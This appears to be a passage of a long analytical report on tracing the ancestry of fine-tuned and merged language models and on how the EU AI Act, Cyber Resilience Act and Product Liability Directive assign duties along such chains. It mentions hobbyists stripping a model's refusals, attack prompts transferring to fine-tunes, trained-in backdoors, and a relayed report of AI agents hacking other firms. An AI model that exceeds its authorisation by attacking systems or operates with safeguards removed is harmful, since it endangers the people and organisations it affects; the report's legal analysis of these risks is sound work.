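The reliability of the test depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four controls picked at random from a varied collection, fewer than 10% of the reported links were real. Nikolić and colleagues note that two medical models may give similar answers only because they do the same job. An investigator examining the health app would therefore need other medical models as controls. Otherwise, the app might appear to descend from any medical model it was compared with.

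*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) describes a newer method that looks for shared mistakes. The method selects 40 multiple-choice questions that a source model consistently gets wrong in a way that an unrelated model seldom does, then checks whether the suspect model chooses the same wrong answers. With the threshold set to allow 1% false positives, it found 87.8% of related pairs among 56 public models, including merges. Nikolić and colleagues' method found 19.4% of them.

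Much of that gap came from the format of the questions. In many tests, the base model received plain text and its descendant received the same text inside a chat template. When every model received plain text, the older method ranked the pairs slightly better overall, although Stemma still found more related pairs at the 1% threshold.

Stemma's test set also includes distilled models, which developers trained on another model's answers. But these models started from the weights of the base they were compared with, so the results don't show whether Stemma could link a distilled model to its teacher when the two share no weights.

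A false-positive rate of 1% is tolerable when an investigator already has a suspect, but not for a search of all of Hugging Face. The platform had about 2.9 million models by July 2026, so such a search could produce about 29,000 false matches. Zhang and colleagues say that nobody should use their scores as the sole basis for attributing a model or taking action against someone.

### Which model came first

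Similarity alone can't show which of two models is the parent, or whether they are siblings. The direction of descent matters because fine-tuning can pass faults only from parent to child. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) set out the problem of reconstructing a whole family tree from weights alone.

Ogawa and colleagues instead look at how well each model predicts the text used for fine-tuning. A child model should keep most of its parent's improvement on earlier fine-tuning text and also improve on the text used to train it. Across 25 small family trees, they identified the correct parent 74% of the time when they had the actual training examples, compared with 17% or less for random guessing. But they assumed that the investigator had every model in the tree and knew what kinds of data the makers had used. They also left out merges, so the method could not reconstruct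 the whole chain in the running example.

### What an investigator could prove about the health app

If the company hands over the app's model, an investigator could compare it with the collective's published base and show with near certainty that the two share weights. The collective's training records could then rule out that both came from some older model.

If both fine-tunes were still online, the merge calculation would give each a share of about half and leave almost nothing unexplained. Neither hobbyist could then plausibly deny that the merge contained their work. If one hobbyist had deleted their model and nobody had kept a copy, the investigator could still estimate the other's share and see that something else had gone into the merge, but could not tell whose work it was.

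The weights would reveal nothing about who made the merge, because any two people who average the same files in the same way get the same result. The name would have to come from somewhere else, such as Hugging Face's account records, which might lead only to a disposable email address.

If the company kept its model secret, the investigator would have to rely on the app's answers. These might link the app to the collective's family of models, but they would be much weaker evidence of which fine-tunes it contained.

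### Descent and causation

Even perfect proof of descent would not show who caused the injury. The app's model could inherit nearly all its weights from the collective but have acquired its dangerous fault from a hobbyist. Descent does give an investigator a reason to examine the earlier models, since some weaknesses are inherited. Ogawa and colleagues cite research showing that prompts designed to attack a base model work better on its fine-tunes than prompts designed to attack unrelated models.

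To find where a fault entered, the investigator has to compare how the models behave at each step. If the app recommended a wrong dose, they could put the user's question to every version 1,000 times, because a model's answers can vary from one attempt to the next. These invented counts of wrong doses show four possible results:

| Version | Fault in the base | Fault from the first hobbyist | Fault from the merge | Fault from the company |
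|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective's base | 200 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| First hobbyist's fine-tune | 200 | 200 | 10 | 10 |
| Second hobbyist's fine-tune | 200 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Merged model | 200 | 100 | 200 | 10 |
| Finished app | 200 | 100 | 200 | 200 |

The model's ancestry is the same in all four cases. In the last one, the model itself is no worse than the collective's base model, and the problem may come from the company's instructions or the documents it gave the model.

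Real results would rarely be so clear, and they would give only a probability that the fine-tune caused any particular injury. If a fine-tune raised the number of wrong doses from 10 to 30 in 1,000 answers, it would have caused about two-thirds of the wrong doses, but nobody could say whether it caused the one that hurt this user.

Ajibode and colleagues found that when producers and consumers of these models suspect a flaw in a parent model, they rely more on testing how their own models behave than on systematically tracing dependencies. Testing the health app this way would require the user's exact conversation and the version of the app that was running at the time. The company may be the only party with both, and if it has deleted either, the investigator may never find out which step caused the harm.

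## Who must comply with the EU AI Act?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, so a regulator can act without waiting for an injury or tracing its cause. Those duties are light for an open model of ordinary size. In the running example, the collective would at most have to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The hobbyists who removed the model's refusals would have no duties under these rules.

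That answer depends on four tests: whether the model is general-purpose, whether somebody has placed it on the EU market commercially, whether a research exemption applies, and who counts as the provider. The main guide to these tests is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines. They still appear to be current. *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update from the law firm Mayer Brown, gives two 2026 dates for guidelines on this subject, but the threshold and exemptions it describes match the 2025 text.

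### Is the model general-purpose?

Under the Act, a general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that developers can build into many different products. The European Commission decided that nobody could write a precise list of those tasks, so it uses computation as a stand-in. It normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. For many language models, a developer can estimate the computation as

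$$C \approx 6PD$$

where $C$ is the total FLOP, $P$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The formula gives these results for models built by collectives and pools:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate FLOP | Over $10^{23}$? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Ignorance models | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ | No |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | $6.0 \times 10^{22}$ | No |
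| Consilience, first run | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | $2.9 \times 10^{23}$ | Yes |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 366 billion | $3.9 \times 10^{23}$ | Yes |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ | Yes |
| Running example | 8 billion | 15 trillion | $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ | Yes |

The Commission also accepts estimates based on hardware, which multiply the number of processors by the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. BLOOM's 384 processors ran for three and a half months, which comes to about $5.3 \times 10^{23}$ operations at the speed and utilisation the Commission assumes for a similar processor. The two estimates may differ partly because the hardware figure includes calculations repeated to save memory, which providers can leave out of their count. Both estimates put BLOOM well over the threshold.

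The threshold of $10^{23}$ FLOP is approximate. The Commission based it on eight models with roughly a billion parameters, whose training took between $7.5 \times 10^{22}$ and $6.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. An unusually versatile model can be general-purpose below the threshold, while a model that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose however much computation went into it. INTELLECT-1 is close enough to the threshold that its organiser could not safely ignore the Act.

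The Commission had proposed a lower threshold in a public consultation, drawing on several smaller models that academic groups and non-profits had trained only for research. It later decided that such models were not typical of what the Act should cover. The change helps small volunteer projects only because of their size, since a collective that can get enough computing power faces the same threshold as a company.

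Few models are over the threshold. When the guidelines came out, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 that were and thought another 126 might be, according to *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* in The Stack (the news site, not BigCode's dataset). That count is well over a year old, but even a figure many times higher would be tiny beside the millions of models on Hugging Face. Most of those are modified versions of existing models, which a separate rule covers.

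### Did anyone place it on the market?

The Act applies to a model only once somebody has supplied it in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity". The supplier can be anywhere and need not charge for the model. The European Commission gives uploading a model to a public repository for download in the EU as one example of placing it on the market.

It is less clear whether unpaid volunteers are engaged in commercial activity. In its 2026 answers to common questions, the European Commission wrote only that an open-source release "can constitute a placing on the market". The guidelines refer readers to the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product law. Under the Blue Guide, a non-profit can act commercially, but occasional supplies by charities and hobbyists normally fall outside the rules.

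That probably protects the two hobbyists and the merge author in the running example. The collective is harder to classify. It has no customers, but training a model on 15 trillion tokens is not much like an occasional hobby, and businesses are among the expected users. A project with a company at its centre, such as BigScience with Hugging Face, would find it even harder to argue that its release was unrelated to commerce.

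The Act excludes models that their makers develop and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research. This exemption is narrow. If a collective invites everyone to build products with its model, research is no longer the only purpose, however much the collective also studies the model.

The collective could support its claim to the research exemption with a licence that allows only research. But that licence would disqualify it from the separate open-source exemptions. If a regulator rejected the research claim, perhaps because companies were using the model anyway, the collective would have more obligations than if it had released the model under an open-source licence.

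A maker outside the EU can also exclude the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way". If a company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, the duties fall on that company. The Commission treats it as the model's provider, even though it had no part in the training and may know little about it.

### Who is the provider?

The European Commission has confirmed that the Act's rules on general-purpose models apply only to the provider. The provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark. Someone who contributes data, code or computing time has no duties under these rules unless they are also the provider.

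The guidelines cover projects with many makers in one short passage. If a collaborative or consortium has different people or organisations develop a model for it and places that model on the market, "usually the coordinator of the collaborative or the consortium is the provider", but "the collaborative or the consortium might be the provider" instead. The European Commission gives no test for choosing between them, saying only that the decision must be made case by case.

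The Commission's later answers help a little. The organisation that trains a model may not be the one "contractually, economically, and/or technically in charge", so the Commission considers who had authority over the training, taking any contracts into account. This test suits decentralised training well. Hundreds of strangers supplied computers for INTELLECT-2, but Prime Intellect designed the run, controlled the weights and published the model under its own name, so it would be the obvious provider.

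BLOOM's provider is harder to identify. Hugging Face is the most plausible coordinator of BigScience, because its chief scientific officer held final authority and its employees dealt with the supercomputer. Hosting the files would not by itself make Hugging Face the provider, since the Commission treats the person who uploads a model as its provider, not the repository. However, BLOOM was released under BigScience's name and French public institutions supplied the computer, which both count against treating Hugging Face as the provider.

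If BigScience were the provider, the duties would belong to a group that never had a legal form and stopped work in 2022. The Act's definition includes any "other body", which might cover such a group. But a regulator would still need someone to contact, and that person would probably work for the coordinator, Hugging Face. That alone gives the Commission a strong incentive to treat Hugging Face as the provider.

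BLOOM's provider, if it has one, must comply by 2 August 2027, because the model came out before the rules began to apply in August 2025. The Commission does not expect providers of such early models to retrain them, or to recover information about their training data if that would be disproportionately hard. However, providers must disclose and justify any missing information.

BigCode is also hard to classify. The guidelines mention a single coordinator, but two companies ran BigCode together under a research agreement, and each supplied one of the steering committee's leaders. A network with no organiser at all would be even harder to classify, since neither of the Commission's two options would identify anyone who could respond to an inquiry.

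### What an open release exempts

The Act excuses providers of open-source models from some duties, but not if the model poses "systemic risk". This category covers the most capable models, and the Act presumes that a model belongs in it if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP in total. The Commission can also add a smaller model by decision. The European Commission's summary of the rules gives this division:

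| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model | Systemic-risk model, open or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for obeying EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
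| Test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft | No | No | Yes |

An open-source provider's remaining duties are mainly about copyright. The Commission reasons that publishing a model's weights reveals little about the data used to train it. A summary of that data might help somebody notice that a health model had learned from unreliable sources, but nobody has to remove those sources. For an open model below the systemic-risk threshold, the Act requires almost none of the safety duties a collective might owe.

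One safety-related condition remains. For a model to qualify as open-source, its provider must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. The European Commission expects this information to cover the model's capabilities and limitations and whatever a developer needs to build it into a product. In effect, the provider has to write a basic model card or lose the exemptions, so an anonymous upload with an empty description would not qualify.

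The licence must also let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model. A ban on commercial use disqualifies it, as does a rule that large companies need a separate licence. It is less clear whether licences like BLOOM's, which forbid particular harmful uses, qualify. One paragraph of the guidelines allows hardly any limits on use beyond requiring credit and sharing on similar terms, but another allows safety restrictions if they are proportionate and address a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. The second paragraph is more specific, so BLOOM's licence has a reasonable chance of qualifying, but someone would have to check each forbidden use against those conditions.

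Finally, the provider cannot make money from access to the model. The Commission interprets this broadly:

| Counts as monetisation | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Free academic use but paid commercial use | Optional paid services alongside a freely usable model |
| Compulsory payment for support, training or maintenance | Optional paid support |
| Offering the model only on the provider's own site, with a fee or paid advertisements | A premium version with extra tools, if the basic model stays free and open |
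| Requiring users' personal data for access, unless this is strictly for security and brings no commercial gain | Transactions between microenterprises (very small businesses) |

Grants and donated computing time are on neither list. They should not affect a collective's exemptions, because the Commission looks at what users must give in return for the model. A collective that hired staff with donations, as EleutherAI did, would therefore keep its exemptions, and one that sold optional help to hospitals could keep them too.

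### When a modifier becomes a provider

Everyone else in a derivation chain may be a "downstream modifier". The European Commission considers a modifier the provider of the changed model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third as much computation as the original model's training.

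In the running example, the collective's training took

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 7.2 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}$$

so the threshold for a modifier is $2.4 \times 10^{23}$. Each hobbyist used 1 billion tokens, which comes to

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (1 \times 10^9) = 4.8 \times 10^{19} \text{ FLOP}$$

This is 5,000 times too little. A hobbyist would have to train the model on 5 trillion tokens to become a provider.

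If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much computation the original model took, the Commission sets the modifier's limit at one-third of the general threshold, or about $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the limit is one-third of the systemic-risk threshold, or about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. These limits are usually stricter than those based on the original model's actual computation, because most models in each category exceed its threshold. If the collective had kept its computation secret, the hobbyists' limit would have fallen to about a seventh of its true value, but it would still have been nearly 700 times the computation they used.

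A modifier who becomes a provider is normally responsible only for the change. They must document what they did, and their copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the data they added. But someone who changes a systemic-risk model enough to become a provider takes on all the duties for the resulting model, including testing it, reducing its risks and notifying the Commission.

The rule applies to each modifier separately, which creates a problem for long chains. Suppose four groups in turn each train the collective's model on another 3.75 trillion tokens. Each uses $1.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, which is under the limit. Together they do as much training as the collective did, and the final model may have little in common with the first. Yet on this reading, none of the four is its provider. The guidelines do not specify whether the "original model" in a chain is the first one or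 the one the latest modifier downloaded. The second interpretation would not solve the problem, because it would raise the limit for each successive group.

### How should a merge be counted?

The merge author in the running example only did arithmetic on finished files, without any training. Under an annex to the guidelines, when somebody creates a model by combining weights, the computation used to train those weights counts towards the new model's cumulative total, which determines whether it crosses the systemic-risk threshold.

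This works well enough for models with separate histories. But averaging usually succeeds only when the models share a base, and the annex does not explain whether to count the base's training once or once for each parent. Suppose two people fine-tune a model with 70 billion parameters that its maker trained on 15 trillion tokens, and a third person merges the results. The fine-tuning adds almost nothing, so the two possible totals are

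$$\text{base counted once: } 6 \times (70 \times 10^9) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 6.3 \times 10^{24}$$

$$\text{base counted twice: } 2 \times 6.3 \times 10^{24} = 1.26 \times 10^{25}$$

The second total is over $10^{25}$, so the Act would presume that the merge was a systemic-risk model, although neither parent was.

This gap depends on how the text is read, and the Commission has adopted neither reading. Counting the base once makes more sense. Elsewhere in the annex, the Commission asks providers to include all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, and the base was trained only once. Counting it separately for each parent would also produce absurd results. Someone who merged 14 fine-tunes of the collective's small model would reach $1.0 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, and averaging a file with an exact copy of itself would double the total.

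The same ambiguity could affect the one-third rule. Suppose the merge author starts with one fine-tune and treats the other as the modification. If the base model's compute is counted again, the modification uses as much compute as the original model, and almost every merge author would be a provider. If the base is counted once, the merge author in the running example has added only the $4.8 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP of a hobbyist's fine-tune and has no provider obligations.

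A merge author whose model crossed the systemic-risk line could argue that it was far less capable than the most advanced models, and the Commission can remove the classification on that basis. But the author must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line, and the duties apply until the Commission agrees. This is a lot to expect of a hobbyist. A sentence in the annex stating that shared training counts only once would avoid the problem.

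### The dispute over the one-third rule

The obvious objection to the rule is that measuring computation identifies the wrong people, if the purpose is to find those whose changes make models dangerous. A fine-tuner can remove a model's refusals with very little computation, as both hobbyists did, but a group that carefully trained the model on 5 trillion more tokens of Finnish text and left its refusals intact would become a provider.

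The European Commission admits that computation is "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, but chose it for several reasons. Developers can estimate it fairly easily, usually before they begin. A relative threshold also treats large and small models alike, since the same fine-tuning data takes more computation on a larger model. And a modification that exceeds the threshold has probably used a lot of new data, so a new data summary and copyright policy are worth having. The Commission thinks few modifiers reach the threshold today but expects more to do so as fine-tuning grows.

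In its shorter summary, the European Commission says it also set the threshold high so that "the vast majority of developers" could build on existing models without much regulation. Thousands of people who publish small fine-tunes would otherwise have to work out whether they were providers, and many might stop publishing.

Part of the disagreement is about how strictly to apply the one-third threshold. The underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third figure is only "indicative". In principle, the Commission could decide that a small fine-tune had changed a model enough to make its modifier a provider. But the Commission's summary says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they exceed one-third, which leaves little room for other cases.

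Even the underlying test might not cover the hobbyists. Removing a refusal doesn't make a model more general, and it may not change the model's capabilities, because the model already had the knowledge it was refusing to share. Systemic risk is a category for the most advanced models, and the collective's model is not one of them. When the Commission decides whether a model belongs in that category, it disregards any safeguards the provider has added, on the grounds that the underlying risk remains. By the same logic, removing safeguards would not change the classification.

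A lower threshold would improve safety less than critics might hope. If the hobbyists became providers of ordinary open-source models, they would have to write a copyright policy and summarise 1 billion tokens of training data. They would not have to test whether the model still refused dangerous requests, or tell anyone if it didn't. The main weakness of the EU's rules in the running example is therefore what they require of providers, and changing who counts as a provider would not fix that.

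The threshold matters more for systemic-risk models, whose providers must test them and reduce their risks. The Commission moves these duties to a developer who makes a major modification, arguing that the original provider could not reasonably foresee the effect of such a large change. This implies that the original provider should foresee and plan for smaller changes, including attempts to remove the safeguards. That duty would be reasonable for a company with a large safety team, but a volunteer collective could meet it only before release.

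In *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis of changes to general-purpose AI models (GPAIMs), the law firm Orrick also points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines establish who must ensure that a change below the threshold complies with the Act. A model fine-tuned on new data may have different biases and risks, but perhaps nobody has to update its documentation. Orrick thinks the rules imply that the original provider remains responsible, even for changes it did not make.

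The collective could not do that, because it does not know who has fine-tuned its model. That is also not the most natural reading. The Commission's description of the documentation a provider must keep up to date includes later development by the provider or on its behalf, and treats changes by other people separately. It seems more likely that nobody is responsible for documenting the small changes.

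A better rule might compare a model's behaviour before and after the change, but nearly identical fine-tuning runs can produce different safety scores, so a developer could become a provider partly by chance. Under the Commission's threshold, everyone at least gets the same answer. The Commission has said it may in future use benchmarks to decide whether a model is general-purpose, and it could do the same for modifications once the tests are more reliable.

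### The company behind the app

Under the Act, the company in the running example is the provider of an AI *system*, the finished product that contains a model. It isn't the model's provider, because it did not train or change the model. The Act reserves "deployer" for someone who uses a system. Since 2 August 2026, companies that offer chatbots have had to make sure people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious.

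Stricter duties, including risk management and human oversight, apply to "high-risk" systems. The health app could be high-risk if it counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. The duties for such products begin on 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards were not ready. It did not change the duties of model providers.

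A provision in the Omnibus could greatly affect derivation chains by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with anyone who supplies a model or component for it. The agreement must set out the information and help the supplier will give. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. On a literal reading, the health company would need a signed agreement with whoever supplied its model. It could not get one from an anonymous merge author, and a collective with no legal form might be unable to sign. The Omnibus also makes breaches of this duty punishable by fines.

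If regulators apply the provision literally, it could stop companies from building high-risk products on models of unknown origin, which the one-third rule does not prevent. It could also stop them from using well-documented models made by volunteers who do not want to sign contracts with strangers.

Since 2 December 2026, the Omnibus has also made it illegal to market an AI system that can foreseeably produce sexual abuse images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, unless the system has reasonable protections against this. Suitable protections include cleaning the training data and teaching the model to refuse. Legislators recognised that what a provider can reasonably do to correct misuse depends on how it released the system, and gave open-source release as an example.

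The ban applies to systems, and the Commission regards a model on its own as only a component of a system. The ban might therefore not cover a merge author who uploads an image generator's weights, but it would cover someone who adds a simple interface to the same weights and offers the result commercially. Still, the ban shows that EU legislators can write a rule about missing safeguards without measuring computation.

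### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on model providers have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand information, test a model, require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a collective with no income could in theory be fined up to 15 million euros.

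The office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues", according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's newsletter. CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* adds that the office expects to use its formal powers when such talks fail. The mildest of these is the request for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect.

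*Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, reports that more than 30 providers received requests. Some concerned the safety of the most advanced models. Others concerned copyright and transparency, and went particularly to providers that had skipped the voluntary talks or had not published a summary of their training data. Open-source providers must also publish that summary, so a volunteer project that failed to do so could receive a similar request.

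The best-known cases involve large companies. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that the AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other firms, and adds that lawyers disagree about the Act's scope. A regulator with limited staff has good reason to start with such companies, because they are easy to find and their models could do more damage than the collective's.

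If the office did investigate the health app's model, it could question the collective about its copyright policy and data summary. National authorities would normally supervise the app itself, because the company and the model's provider are separate businesses. Neither process would compensate the injured user, who would have to rely on liability law.

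## Are people who give software away liable for harm in the EU?

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, volunteers who publish free software outside any business are not liable for harm it causes, but a firm that builds it into a product is. The rule applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It follows a long debate about ordinary open-source code, in which unpaid developers were an issue well before anyone merged language models.

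### The argument over free software

Open-source licences let anyone use, change and share a program, and nearly all of them disclaim any warranty. The disclaimer seems fair for a script somebody wrote for fun, but it is harder to defend once large companies depend on the script, as they often do.

In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the software that encrypted much of the web's traffic. Attackers could use the flaw to read passwords and keys from a server's memory. OpenSSL had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Rich companies had relied on the code without paying anyone to check it.

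Log4Shell, disclosed in December 2021, was a flaw in a logging tool that volunteers maintain for the Apache Software Foundation. The volunteers published fixes that month. But a fix protected a product only after its maker installed it, and many firms did not know whether their products contained the tool.

The XZ backdoor of March 2024 was deliberate. Somebody using the name Jia Tan had spent about two years helping the overworked maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression tool, and gained the right to publish new versions. Jia Tan then hid code in the tool that could give an attacker control of other people's computers. A Microsoft engineer noticed it by chance before most systems had installed it. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, so anyone harmed could have sued only the maintainer, whom Jia Tan had deceived.

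Opponents of liability argue that volunteers earn no income from the software to pay for damages or insurance, and can't control who uses it. Faced with that risk, they say, a volunteer would sensibly stop publishing, as one of the maintainers Bartsch and colleagues interviewed predicted. Supporters reply that if everyone can rely on the disclaimer in the licence, an injured person has nobody to claim from and firms have little reason to pay for repairs. A company could also label a product "free" to escape liability while earning money from it in another way.

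Both sides can be right, because the fear of driving people away is strongest for unpaid makers, while the worry about unrepaired faults is mostly about companies that profit from the code. In October 2024 the EU adopted two laws, one on cybersecurity and one on compensation, that make roughly this distinction.

### The Cyber Resilience Act and its stewards

The European Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in September 2022. It requires manufacturers to make connected hardware and software secure and to fix vulnerabilities (weaknesses an attacker could exploit). The first draft excluded non-commercial open-source software, but treated charging for technical support, which is how many open-source projects fund themselves, as a possible sign of commercial activity. Wikipedia's *Cyber Resilience Act* records that several open-source organisations warned of a "chilling effect" on development.

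Legislators narrowed the definition of commercial activity in the final text of the Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). Under its preamble, charging a support fee that only recovers actual costs does not count as commercial activity, and neither does accepting donations without the aim of making a profit. A free component that other firms will build into their products falls under the manufacturers' rules only if its original maker earns money from it. Someone who contributes code to a project they are not responsible for has no duties under the Act.

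That left a lot of important software with nobody in charge of its security. The Act therefore created the "open-source software steward", an organisation that gives sustained support to free software meant for commercial use and does much to keep it viable. A steward is typically a foundation that hosts a project's code and guides its development. The European Union's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024) mainly requires stewards to have a cybersecurity policy that they can show to others.

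| | Steward | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Keep a documented policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities | Assess the risks, design the product securely and check its components |
| Repair | Encourage the developers to fix faults | Supply security updates, normally for at least five years |
| Reporting | Report exploited vulnerabilities if it takes part in development, and serious incidents affecting the systems it provides for development | Report every exploited vulnerability and serious incident affecting the product |
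| Regulators | Cooperate on request | Demonstrate that the product complies |
| Maximum fine | None | 15 million euros or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities and serious incidents. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). A final report is due within 14 days of a fix for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month for a serious incident. Most of the Act's other duties, including those in the article on stewards, apply from 11 December 2027.

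The Act also deals with the problem that Heartbleed exposed. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in an open-source component must tell the component's maintainer and share any fix it has written. The project therefore gets some of the manufacturer's work, though this rule does not require the manufacturer to pay the maintainer.

The Commission adopted guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Open Source For You reports that voluntary donations and sponsorship do not make a project commercial, but a "donation" does if users must in effect pay it to get the software or its essential updates. In the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*, an industry coalition lists the status of stewards among the concerns that the guidance did not resolve.

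### Are model weights software?

It is unclear whether the Cyber Resilience Act covers a model's weights on their own. The Act defines software as the part of an information system that consists of "computer code". BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software* interprets this as any code that can instruct a computer. Weights cannot do this until a separate program reads them and does the calculations. The preamble also mentions openly shared "software and data", which suggests that legislators saw a difference between the two. However, the weights determine nearly everything the program does, so a rule that covered only the program would miss most of what matters.

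Whether the Act covers weights makes little difference to a company that sells a finished app, because the app is plainly software and the company must secure all of it. It matters more to collectives. EleutherAI's non-profit institute could be the steward of its testing tool, which is ordinary code, but it could be the steward of a model only if the Act covers weights. BigScience could not have been a steward, because a steward must be a legal person and BigScience was not one. A collective can therefore avoid even a steward's light duties by never forming a legal entity.

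The Act would also help with only some of the faults in a model. A backdoor that someone trained into the weights might well count as a vulnerability, but a tendency to recommend the wrong dose would not, because no attacker is involved.

### What the Product Liability Directive changes

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) covers compensation and replaces a directive from 1985. It imposes strict liability, so a manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it took all reasonable care. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The rules that matter most for a chain of makers appear in both the binding articles and the recitals, the numbered explanatory paragraphs that precede them.

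| Rule | Recital | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Software is a product, and the provider of an AI system is a manufacturer | 13 | 4 |
| Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt | 14 | 2(2) |
| A manufacturer that builds exempt software into its product is liable for the software's defects | 15 | 8(1) |
| The maker of a defective commercial component is liable alongside the maker of the product | 36 | 8(1) |
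| Someone who substantially modifies a product and then markets it counts as its manufacturer | 39 | 8(2) |
| If several parties are liable, the injured person can claim the whole loss from any of them | 53 | 12(1) |
| A small software maker can agree with a manufacturer that the manufacturer will not reclaim the money from it | 54 | 12(2) |

The directive's exemption for free software is more generous to a collective than the AI Act, under which uploading a model to a public repository can place it on the market. Under Recital 14 of the directive, publishing on an open repository does not count as supplying the market unless it is part of a commercial activity, and supply by a non-profit is normally not commercial. But the directive does apply if the supplier charges for the software, or asks for personal data that it uses for anything beyond the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

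Recital 14 requires free and open-source software to have an open licence, so it is unclear whether a model qualifies if its licence forbids certain harmful uses, as BLOOM's does. The same doubt arises under the AI Act. Even if the model doesn't qualify, its manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never placed the model on the market, which the directive defines in terms of commercial activity. A restrictive licence could therefore leave a volunteer with more to prove, but would not by itself make the volunteer liable.

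The definition of a substantial modification also departs from the AI Act. It contains no threshold for computation. If product safety rules set no test of their own, a modification is substantial when it meets two conditions:

- it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee;
- it creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or raises the risk.

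Removing a model's refusals could meet the second condition, however little training it took. But if the collective in the running example wrote in a risk assessment that somebody would probably remove the refusals, a fine-tuner could argue under the first condition that the change was foreseen and so was not substantial. The wording allows this argument, although it would be strange for a careful warning to excuse the person it was about.

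A modifier also has a defence if the harm came from a part of the product that the modification did not affect. This defence works well for machines, since a mechanic can replace the brakes and leave the engine alone. Fine-tuning can alter every weight in a model, so there may be no unaffected part. A court would probably have to ask instead whether the model made the same mistake before the change.

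The agreement in the last row of the table protects small commercial makers only from the manufacturer reclaiming the money. The injured person can still sue the small firm directly. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that the German and Slovak draft laws left the provision out. The German government considered it unnecessary because ordinary contract law already allows such agreements.

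### Which countries are ready

EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass national laws that put the Product Liability Directive into effect. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by late summer, and 12 other states had drafts. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

Germany has since joined the first group. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) announced a parliamentary vote for 8 October, and the governing coalition's press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), says that the Bundestag passed the law that week. The German rules will cover apps and AI systems from 9 December, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). Austria will almost certainly be late. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky,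 2026) reported on 4 December that the government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

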